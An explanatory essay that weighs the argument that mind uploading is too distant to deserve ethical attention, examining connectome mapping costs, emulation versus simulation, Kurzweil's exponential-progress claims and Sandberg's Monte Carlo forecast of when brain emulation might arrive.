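# Is Mind Uploading Too Far Off to Deserve Ethical Attention Now?

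## What uploading is and the argument that it is too far off to matter

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would transfer or copy a person's mind to a computer by reproducing their brain in software. Nobody has done it to a human or any other mammal, and few people are trying. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Philosophers have nonetheless argued for years about whether a person would survive uploading, what others would owe an uploaded person, and who might be harmed. A common response is that this discussion is premature because the technology is at least decades away.

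### From a dead brain to a running program

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several routes to uploading. Tiny robots might replace neurons (nerve cells) one at a time, or a future scanner might read a living brain without harming it, though no such scanner is expected soon. Chalmers reports wide agreement that a cruder three-step method, which involves cutting up a preserved brain, may come first.

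Uploading requires a scan of the brain. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. Researchers have connectomes for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for the adult fruit fly. They have mapped about one cubic millimetre of a human brain at this resolution, and had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

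Then programmers turn the scan into a model. Each neuron becomes a set of equations for how its electrical state changes as signals reach it. Each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, gets a strength and rules for how that strength changes with use. A scan of dead tissue leaves out much of this information. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, whom the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, says that giving each synapse one fixed strength would be like describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports. Researchers try to supply the missing information by recording neural activity in living animals and learning how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its activity. They hope to build the model without a theory of the mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg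 and Bostrom (2008) supposed that it would be enough to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, even if nobody could explain how the whole brain produces thought.

Finally, the model has to run, and it needs senses, limbs and surroundings, which means either a simulated body in a virtual world or a robot. In early 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of this last step at insect scale. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright describes a virtual fly that scurries about, wipes dust off its antennae and eats simulated banana, its body driven by a fruit fly connectome of around 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

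### Emulation, simulation, and whose brain it is

Whether Eon uploaded a fly depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation, which the field takes from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation is a model that reproduces what a system does, but not necessarily how it does it. A whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal workings closely enough to behave as the brain does, for the same reasons.

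Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output. The brain moves from state to state by some rule *f*, and its state fixes its output through some function *g*:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

The computer model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from how the states are labelled. No model could strictly pass even the test for simulation, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow until the model no longer matched the brain. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own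 random noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report having no such memory.

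The virtual fly falls somewhere in between. Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross calls it "a copy of a biological brain", and its wiring did come from a real fly. But its neurons are simple units that add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold, and such units rank one step below the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' scale from pure simulation to full emulation. The fly's coordinated movement also depends partly on a layer of abstract motor commands that Eon took from other researchers' work, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026).

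Even a perfect emulation of a human brain need not be an upload of anyone. A generic emulation combines data from many brains and so preserves no individual's memories or personality. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for emulation include one close to this, which they call "species generic", where the emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a human being. At the next level, the emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. At a still higher level, which Sandberg and Bostrom leave to philosophers, the emulation continues the original person, so that it would be rational for that person to care about its future as their own.

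A generic human emulation might hold a conversation, learn a trade and perhaps suffer. It would still not be an upload of anyone, because no one who had lived before would find their own past in it. Myers writes from the perspective of someone who wants to be uploaded, "it does me no good if you build your brain in the machine". A generic emulation could well come earlier than an upload, because its builders could pool data from many brains and would not need a complete and faithful scan of any single one. It would raise some of the same moral worries.

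Those worries are large. Software is easy to copy, so there could be a thousand copies of an uploaded person, and Sandberg and Bostrom think the economic effects could be immense. Something that works like a brain might also feel pain. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, raises consent, access, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions the danger of one's mind running on a system owned by someone with other interests. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it.

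### The too-far-off argument

A sceptic can grant that all of this would be grave and still decline to discuss it, on the following grounds:

1. Uploading will not be possible for decades, if ever.
2. What will not be possible for decades has no claim on ethical attention now.
3. Therefore, uploading has no claim on ethical attention now.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but people seldom state the argument this fully. More often they state premise 1, with some scorn, and leave the reader to supply premise 2. Premise 2 is the argument's moral claim, and it is a strong one because it rules out every kind of ethical attention, from a philosopher's article to an act of parliament. Many people who agree with it would, if pressed, say only that remote technologies deserve less attention than today's problems.

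People have at least four reasons for believing it, and they are independent of one another.

One reason to wait is that nobody knows enough yet to reason soundly about uploading. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has made a version of this argument against what critics call speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate about technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible. Enthusiasts take the argument seriously too. Sandberg and Bostrom kept ethics out of the 2007 workshop behind their study, partly because they thought such discussions would benefit from a fuller understanding of the brain. But they did not think the whole subject should wait. They wrote that where the stakes may be extremely high, weak methods are better than ignoring the problem. Someone could accept this reason for waiting and no other. A neuroscientist might care about people in 2100 as much as people today, have time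 to spare, and believe that early rules can work, yet still refuse to say what anyone would owe an upload because nobody knows which features of the brain it would keep.

Another reason is that attention is scarce. The physicist Richard Jones ends his Soft Machines essay, *Your mind will not be uploaded*, with the worry that talk of uploading distorts how funders divide money between fields, perhaps at the expense of research into neurodegenerative disease. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that investing in digital immortality rather than in the Earth's ecosystems seems "both impractical and selfish". Both object to effort spent on *achieving* uploading. Asking whether anyone should achieve it is a separate task that takes far less effort, so their objections need a further step to support premise 2. But scarce attention can be a reason without their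 objections. A member of a hospital ethics committee could accept the arguments about uploading, give future people full moral weight, and think early work would help, yet still leave the topic off the agenda because this month's patients need decisions.

Some people hold instead that distant effects count for less. In its barest form this is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. An economist of this persuasion might think the problems of uploading easy to foresee, believe that a law passed now would prevent them, and have an idle institute ready to draft it. She would still put a small figure on the harm prevented, because the victims live in 2090. (For premise 2 to follow, the figure has to be close to zero.)

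The remaining reason is futility, the claim that nothing useful can be done so early. A legislator who gives future people equal weight, trusts the philosophers' reasoning and has time to work on the issue may still wait, because he expects that any statute on uploads he drafts today will be discarded once his successors can see the actual machines.

Against him, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) accepts that useful emulations are not imminent but sees this as an advantage, because nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. If that is right, the legislator's successors will know more about emulations but may judge them less fairly, because by then people will be profiting from them. The environmental ethicist Ronald Sandler suggests in Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* that early work can be useful even if uploads never arrive, since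 "thinking about the limit case can teach you about the near-term case."

The reasons are independent, so rebutting one does not answer someone who holds another. A breakthrough in neuroscience, for example, would weaken the appeal to ignorance but would not affect the economist's argument.

### Far off, improbable, impossible

Premise 1 has a trouble of its own. The words "for decades, if ever" run together three claims that people often fail to separate.

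An event is far off if it will take a long time to arrive, if it arrives at all. It is improbable if it has only a small chance of happening, whatever the date, and impossible if it has no chance. The next return of Halley's Comet, in 2061, is far off but practically certain. A large asteroid hitting the Earth next year would be improbable, though very near, and a perpetual motion machine is impossible.

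If uploading is impossible, there will never be an upload to protect or a customer to warn, and the sceptic doesn't need premise 2. If it is improbable, the small chance has to be weighed against the size of the stakes, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that "even low probability events of such magnitude merit investigation". If it is merely far off, the stakes are just as high and the sceptic's argument depends entirely on premise 2. A sceptic who shows that uploading is far off and then treats it as impossible has left that premise undefended.

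Jones bluntly tells his readers that "if you are alive now, your mind will not be uploaded". He treats whether uploading is impossible in principle as a separate question. He argues that it is impossible, based on the randomness of molecular processes in the brain, but "only very tentatively".

Myers comes closer to calling uploading impossible. He writes that copying a brain exactly into some other medium is "not a realistic proposal", and he thinks the obstacle is not just complexity but also physical limits on how precisely anyone can manipulate individual molecules. This objection would be decisive if an upload had to match the original molecule for molecule, but Sandberg and Bostrom assume that it would not. Emulation as they conceive it requires some level of detail, perhaps the synapse, at which a simplified description captures everything that matters about the finer events below.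 They concede that proving the brain has no such level would show that whole-brain emulation is infeasible. No one has yet produced such a proof or identified the level.

Some of the public disagreement about when uploading will arrive is narrower than it looks. Miller's "wild guess" was that a connectome the size of a human brain might take centuries. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Miller had ignored the pace of technological progress, and that there was a very good chance of brain uploads "within a century or two at most". Marcus is the more optimistic of the two, but even his claim is consistent with uploading being decades away.

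Only people like the inventor Ray Kurzweil reject premise 1 outright. Kushner, in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, quotes him as saying that "increasingly, we'll be backing up the information in our brains". Wissner-Gross expects minds to start moving to the cloud within five to ten years, though he said so as his company was beginning to raise money for the attempt. Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity is Nearer* that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and he expects almost all the coming breakthroughs, including those in brain technology, to follow from this trend.

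## The reply from exponential progress in digital technology

Kurzweil disputes premise 1 because he thinks people who say that uploading is decades away estimate the remaining time from the progress so far, assuming a steady pace. If progress keeps doubling, that method makes a goal look hopeless until shortly before researchers reach it.

### How doubling hides a near goal

One of Kurzweil's favourite cases is the Human Genome Project, a fifteen-year effort to read all of human DNA. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he recalls that halfway through, in the mid-1990s, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome. At a steady pace, they would have needed another seven centuries. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings are enough to get from 1 percent to 100 percent. According to a talk summary from the Long Now Foundation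 (2005), sceptics still thought they were right in year ten and were astounded when the project finished on schedule.

The general rule is:

*years needed = doubling time × log₂(remaining factor)*

The remaining factor is how many times larger the measured quantity still has to become, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed. For the genome, this gives 1 × log₂(100), or about 6.6 years. For a falling price, the halving time replaces the doubling time.

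If computing power grows exponentially, even an enormous increase in the computing needed adds relatively little time. According to Scientific American, the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has argued that an upload might have to include every atom of the brain, and that the computing power for this is out of the question unless one's descendants survive for "galactic timescales". A brain has roughly a trillion times as many atoms as synapses. If the computing needed grows in proportion, simulating atoms rather than synapses would require forty more doublings of computing power. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about sixteen months, and at that pace forty doublings take about 53 years.

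So a reasonable person looking at today's brain maps might say "centuries away" even if the real wait were thirty years. Kurzweil says people have already made this mistake once, with artificial intelligence. In remarks collected on an updates page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a 2000 Stanford conference on his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. About 80 percent of the several hundred experts there agreed it would come but expected it to take a hundred years, which now looks much less likely than his estimate.

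### The law of accelerating returns

All of this depends on the doubling continuing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expects it to continue mainly because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He adds that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up progress further. He regards this acceleration as a general law of evolutionary processes, covering life on Earth as well as human inventions.

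For computing he offers a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

*V = c₁W* and *dW/dt = c₂V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *dW/dt = c₁c₂W*. The growth rate of knowledge is proportional to how much there already is, so knowledge grows exponentially, doubling every *ln 2/(c₁c₂)* years. If spending also grows, the doubling time shrinks.

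The argument depends on the second equation. That equation is plausible for computers, because engineers use existing chips to design new ones. It is much less obvious for neuroscience, since a finished map of a fly's brain does not make the next microscope faster.

Kurzweil nevertheless applies the law to technology in general. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he argued that the rate doubles every decade, so they would take only 25 years. (Smooth doubling gives about 30. He seems to have treated progress throughout each decade as if it had the speed reached only at the decade's end.) Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects that charts of this kind extend a pattern from the computer industry to all technology and have no standing among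 academic historians of technology.

Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed in twenty years. He expects human-level AI by 2029, a link between the brain's cortex and the cloud in the 2030s, and around 2045 the "Singularity", his name for a merger of human and machine intelligence too profound for people today to comprehend. He still gave 2029 and 2045 in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. But according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), his latest book dates the Singularity only to "some time in the 2040s".

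None of these is strictly a date for uploading. In Kurzweil's merger, artificial neurons gradually do more of a living person's thinking, which doesn't require slicing up the brain. But in 2001 he predicted that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan a brain from inside its capillaries, and Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge* reports both the 2045 date and his expectation of mental backups. It is therefore reasonable to use 2045 as a Kurzweilian date for uploading.

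His 2024 book adds that in the early 2020s humanity entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". But an exponential curve has no such part, because it grows by the same factor in every equal period of time. Where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Only a particular target on the curve, such as a complete genome, can be near or far.

### From doubling to ethics

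The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his collaborators use exponential progress to justify studying the ethics of uploading now. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people to judge stories about a scientist who uploads his mind. Their introduction notes that some people feel the ethics of uploading will not be urgent or relevant for at least the next twenty years or so. They reply that researchers have put a copy of a roundworm's nervous system inside a robot and digitised part of a rat's brain. Since digital technologies develop exponentially, they argue, "we might be facing the actuality of these technologies sooner or later", so informed discussion should start "well in advance".

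"Sooner or later" is a weak conclusion to draw from exponential growth, since even a sceptic who thinks uploading will take two centuries can agree with it. The case for early attention depends more on the words "well in advance", which concern how long before a technology arrives preparation has to begin. That claim could be true even if progress were slow. The same research group later left out the exponential argument. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) say only that philosophers have given uploading serious thought, "realistic or not", before asking who approves of it.

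A curve that looks flat until late is also hard to recognize early. In a blog post on Kurzweil's forecast of runaway economic growth, Econlib (2005) asked readers how anyone would know they were on such a path until they were almost there. If progress looks slow until late, people cannot tell from slow progress whether mind uploading will arrive suddenly or never arrive.

Measurement can help identify exponential progress early, because steady doubling shows up as a straight line on a logarithmic scale even when the absolute amounts are tiny. The genome project's yearly doubling was visible when the project was 1 percent complete, and researchers knew how many letters of DNA were left. To apply the same formula to uploading, someone has to name a quantity, show that it has been doubling, and say how much of it an upload would take.

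### Spelling with the brain, 2002 to 2023

Nordmann found people doing this with far too little data. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. These devices carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute by 2006. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", the minutes continue, a speed similar to natural speech might be possible by 2020.

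"A similar rate of progress" could mean exponential or linear growth. Five letters a minute is about one word a minute, and ordinary English speech runs at around 150, so the devices had to become about 150 times faster to match it. Going from 2 bits a minute to 40 in four years means doubling every eleven months, and at that rate the devices would have caught up with speech around the start of 2013. If progress instead meant adding 9.5 bits a minute each year, the average since 2002, they would have managed about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some four words.

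Neither calculation gives natural speech in 2020. To get that date, the speed has to double about every two years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that rate, and Nordmann suspected that the workshop's participants were implicitly relying on it. He thought it was a poor model, because chipmakers had helped to make the law true by using it as a roadmap, and nobody was doing the same for spelling devices.

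Both sides were wrong about what happened next. No device reached the speed of natural speech by 2013 or by 2020. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, with roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Linear growth would have given about five words a minute by then. If we ignore the errors, speed doubled about every two and three-quarter years from 2006. People who expected exponential growth were closer than those who expected linear growth, but the doubling time they could have calculated from the 2002 and 2006 figures was wrong by a factor of three.

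Nordmann had another objection, which the new implants do not resolve. He wrote that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because a thought has meaning, and nobody knows whether meanings are located in individual brains at all. The 2023 implants avoid this difficulty by picking up the signals with which the brain tries to move the lips, tongue and jaw, and software works out the intended words. That is enough for a person who wants to talk, but an upload would have to reproduce whatever happens in the brain before it sends these signals.

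### The price of mapping a neuron

Uploading requires a connectome, and connectomes have become much cheaper to make. The worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the physician who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. (Zanichelli and colleagues give that figure for larval zebrafish, while Schons mentions fruit flies.) A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one for about a billion dollars would require the cost to fall to one cent per neuron.

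The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, which is 7.4 halvings, or one every 5.3 years. Reaching one cent would take another 13.3 halvings, or about seventy years at the same pace. A human map would therefore cost a billion dollars in about 2095. A government willing to pay ten billion could have it in the late 2070s.

A single invention can upset this calculation. Proofreaders correct the tracing software when it breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses separate neurons. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that, by Schons's account, cuts this proofreading by a factor of about 80. Its makers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. The network scores whether each proposed join between two fragments is biologically plausible and rejects those that are not.

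An 80-fold cut in the cost of proofreading would reduce the cost of the whole map by less than 80-fold. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Dividing the proofreading cost by 80 lowers the total from $7.2 billion to under $300 million at the low end, and from $21.3 billion to about $560 million at the high end. This 25- to 38-fold reduction is equivalent to about a quarter of a century of progress at the old pace. A second 80-fold cut in proofreading would save less than half of the remaining cost, because imaging would by then make up more than half of it.

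The table below shows how PATHFINDER changes the date when a human map would cost a billion dollars, if proofreading makes up the same share of the cost in small animals as in mice. The last row shows the date if the trend ends with a mouse instead.

| How the trend is drawn | Halving time | Human map for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| From the worm ($16,500) to small animals today ($100) | 5.3 years | about 2095 |
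| The same, then a one-off saving from PATHFINDER | 5.3 years | about 2070 |
| The same, but counting the new, lower price as the latest point on the trend | about 3.2 years | early 2050s |
| From the worm to the mouse ($1,000, for proofreading alone) | 9.6 years | about 2185 |

The trend's main weakness, as the mouse row shows, is that it joins the prices of different things. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fruit fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has many more branches. The worm's price is also odd because it spreads the cost of a pioneering project over only about 300 cells. A proper trend would follow the cost of mapping the same kind of neuron over several decades, and nobody has enough mammal connectomes to draw one. So the dates in the table differ by more than a century, although every row uses simple arithmetic and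 published prices.

Schons's estimates are more hopeful than those in the first row. He also counts on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, and on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. With these and PATHFINDER, he thinks a team could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Scaling that up a thousandfold, he still expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion. If work on small brains succeeds, he guesses that the first human emulation, which he expects to be generic, will come in the late 2040s, though it could come twenty to fifty years later.

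### Ceilings and brakes

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose article "The Singularity Myth" Nordmann recommends, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the beginning of one curve for the whole of another. Growth in nature tends to follow an S-curve. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space run short, and then their numbers level off. The usual formula for such growth is:

*x(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

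Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed, and *t₀* is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t₀*, the formula is almost exactly *L·e^(k(t − t₀))*, an ordinary exponential. At that stage, a high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon produce nearly the same data, so it is impossible to tell from past growth how much is left.

Kurzweil answered this in 2001. He agreed that every method follows an S-curve, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argued that when one method nears its limit, inventors switch to another, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He conceded that matter and energy set a final limit, but thought computing would not approach it this century.

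This reply has held up fairly well for computing. In 2001, Kurzweil claimed that computing power per dollar was growing faster than exponentially. He said it had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, then every two, and by 2001 every year. If the doubling time had kept shrinking like that, it would now be well under a year. His current figure is sixteen months, so by his own numbers the growth has continued but stopped speeding up.

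The history of computing is also a favourable case, because a new method was ready whenever one was needed and customers were waiting to pay for it. Nautilus's reviewer complains that Kurzweil overlooks the many "diversions and dead ends" in the history of technology. A dead end in brain scanning might last a long time, since there is no mass market for partial connectomes.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not produce a human-level mind unless scientists also understood how the brain works, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, so each further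 step gets harder. In Kurzweil's feedback loop, by contrast, each step makes the next one easier.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome contains the instructions for building it and compresses to only some tens of millions of bytes. The brain's trillions of connections, he reasoned, must therefore come from a modest number of repeated patterns.

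That argument is reasonable for the brain's basic design but weaker for uploading. A short set of instructions can be very hard to understand if their effect depends on how proteins fold and how cells interact while an embryo grows. The genome also contains none of a person's memories, so even complete knowledge of the brain's inherited plan would yield, at best, a generic emulation. To upload a particular person, researchers would also have to know how that person's synapses store a lifetime of experience and be able to read it from them.

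### Which inputs have been doubling

Computing power has grown exponentially and may already be close to sufficient for simulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The supercomputer could run a network of that size, but the researchers didn't know most of the brain's actual wiring. Schons explains that they had to guess it from an MRI scan of one author's head, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and that they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

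The capacity to record living neurons has grown exponentially too. In the 1980s, electrodes could record about five cells, taking 200 readings a second from each. Microscopes can now record a million cells at 20 readings a second. Schons calls this a 1,000-fold improvement, but his figures give a 20,000-fold improvement, which means capacity doubled roughly every 2.8 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a 100-fold gain since 2008, which implies almost the same pace. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require a further 860,000-fold improvement, or about 55 more years of doubling at this rate.

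Modis's warning applies here. The million cells lie in a patch of brain a few millimetres wide, near enough to the surface for light to reach, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons expects whole-brain, single-cell recording to remain out of reach for mammals in the near term, despite the growth so far in the number of cells recorded. The remaining option is to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

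There is no known trend in how quickly we are coming to understand neurons. Writers who extend the exponential to brains tend to assume that this understanding will keep pace. *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, for instance, predicts exponential improvement in implants and adds that "at the same time" neurobiology will have reached a detailed understanding of the brain. No measurement supports the second prediction, and it is hard to see what unit could measure such understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do without a theory of the mind, but an emulation still needs the right rules for its neurons and synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, those rules may have to include details ranging from particular proteins to hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

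The formula doesn't help here because it requires a known remaining factor. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares hard scientific problems to mountains in fog, where even the greatest climbers could say little useful about how far away the top is. He adds that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal, and he gives uploading as his example.

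So a sceptic can't establish premise 1 by pointing out how little of a human brain anyone has mapped, since the genome looked just as hopeless at 1 percent. But progress in computers doesn't refute the premise either, because an upload isn't possible until every input it needs is available. The roundworm that Laakasuo and colleagues offered as a sign of rapid progress illustrates this. Scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and Schons notes that a single chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Forty years later there is still no working emulation of the worm. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, while researchers hold it still.

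## Estimating the date from the technologies required

Mind uploading cannot happen until the last of the technologies it requires is ready. A forecaster can therefore estimate a date for each technology and take the latest. This tends to give a later date than considering any one technology alone, even if none is especially slow to develop. For example, if three technologies develop independently and each has an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be ready by then is one in eight.

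### The 2008 roadmap and its levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. They estimated dates only for the computer. People buy faster computers for games, business and science, so computers keep getting faster whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Better microscopes depend on research budgets, and hardly anyone outside the field needs to process a whole brain's worth of tissue blocks with almost no damage.

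The computing power an emulation needs depends on how finely it must copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. At the fourth level, a model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. The fifth adds the voltages, ion channels and currents that make the neuron fire, and splits each neuron into thousands of small compartments. The sixth adds the concentrations of small molecules such as neurotransmitters, and the seventh adds proteins and gene activity. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need something between the fourth and sixth levels. Two hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need finer detail about proteins.

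For each level, they multiplied the number of components by the operations each one needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. The electrical level has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. They then worked out when a given sum would buy a computer that fast. Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

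| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Ordinary computers, $1 billion | Supercomputers, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 |
| Voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 |
| Small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2074 | 2048 |
| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2182 | 2111 |

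Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level is enough, full human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century. But the dates in the table are only for affordable hardware, and emulation would be possible by then only if scanning and translation were also ready.

The trend for ordinary computers has proved far more accurate than the faster trend for supercomputers. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a machine in this class at $600 million. A million dollars therefore buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For 2024, the trend for ordinary computers implied about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which is right to within a factor of about two (ignoring inflation). The trend for supercomputers implied about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is several thousand times too high. AI chips run faster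 by using less precise arithmetic, so this comparison may slightly overstate the faster trend's error, but not by a factor of thousands. The dates based on the slower trend therefore deserve more trust, and they put an electrical-level emulation just before 2050, on a billion-dollar machine.

### Sandberg's random futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced these single dates with a range of probabilities. A Monte Carlo model is a program that draws the unknown quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. If *H*, *S* and *N* are the years when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are ready, the emulation arrives in year

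*T = max(H, S, N)*

To find *H*, the program first draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred on roughly the electrical level, with a spread of about one level. The level determines the computing requirement, *C*. The program then draws a budget for the computer, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

The program also needs a forecast of computing power per dollar, *M(t)*. Sandberg took a published set of historical data and had the program resample it at random, so that some points appeared more than once and others not at all. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to the sample. Each new sample gives a slightly different curve, and small differences in the past become huge ones later. By 2100, the middle 90 percent of the curves cover a range of 37 powers of ten. The hardware is ready in the first year when the budget buys enough computing:

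*M(t) × B ≥ C*

Sandberg had no comparable data for scanning or neuroscience. He assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would begin within the following thirty years. It would then take about ten years to succeed, as the Human Genome Project had, with a standard deviation of also ten years. By neuroscience he meant learning how to turn a scan into a working model. He assumed this work would begin in the same year, but gave it a standard deviation of thirty years because he considered it the hardest part to estimate.

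He ran the program 100,000 times. Of the runs that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In 20 percent of all runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, and no emulation arrived.

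The median of 2064 comes from the 2014 model, although people sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap gave the hardware dates above and its "before mid-century" conclusion.

### One run by hand

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the program draws the electrical level, so that *C* is 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second for every dollar it spends. Suppose also that computing power per dollar follows this curve:

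*log₁₀ M(t) = 3 + 12/(1 + e^(−(t − 2020)/15))*

In 2020 a dollar buys 10⁹ operations per second. This figure then rises towards a ceiling of 10¹⁵ and passes 10¹⁴ in 2056, so *H* is 2056. If work on whole-brain scanning begins in 2031 and takes 14 years, *S* is 2045. If the neuroscience also begins in 2031 and takes 38 years, *N* is 2069. The emulation then arrives in 2069, because the neuroscience is finished last.

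Computers keep improving while the neuroscience remains unfinished. By 2069 the project's $100 million would buy more than enough computing for three emulations at once. Sandberg calls this overshoot. In his most extreme runs, a million dollars would buy billions of emulations on the first day, though he was unsure how plausible these cases are.

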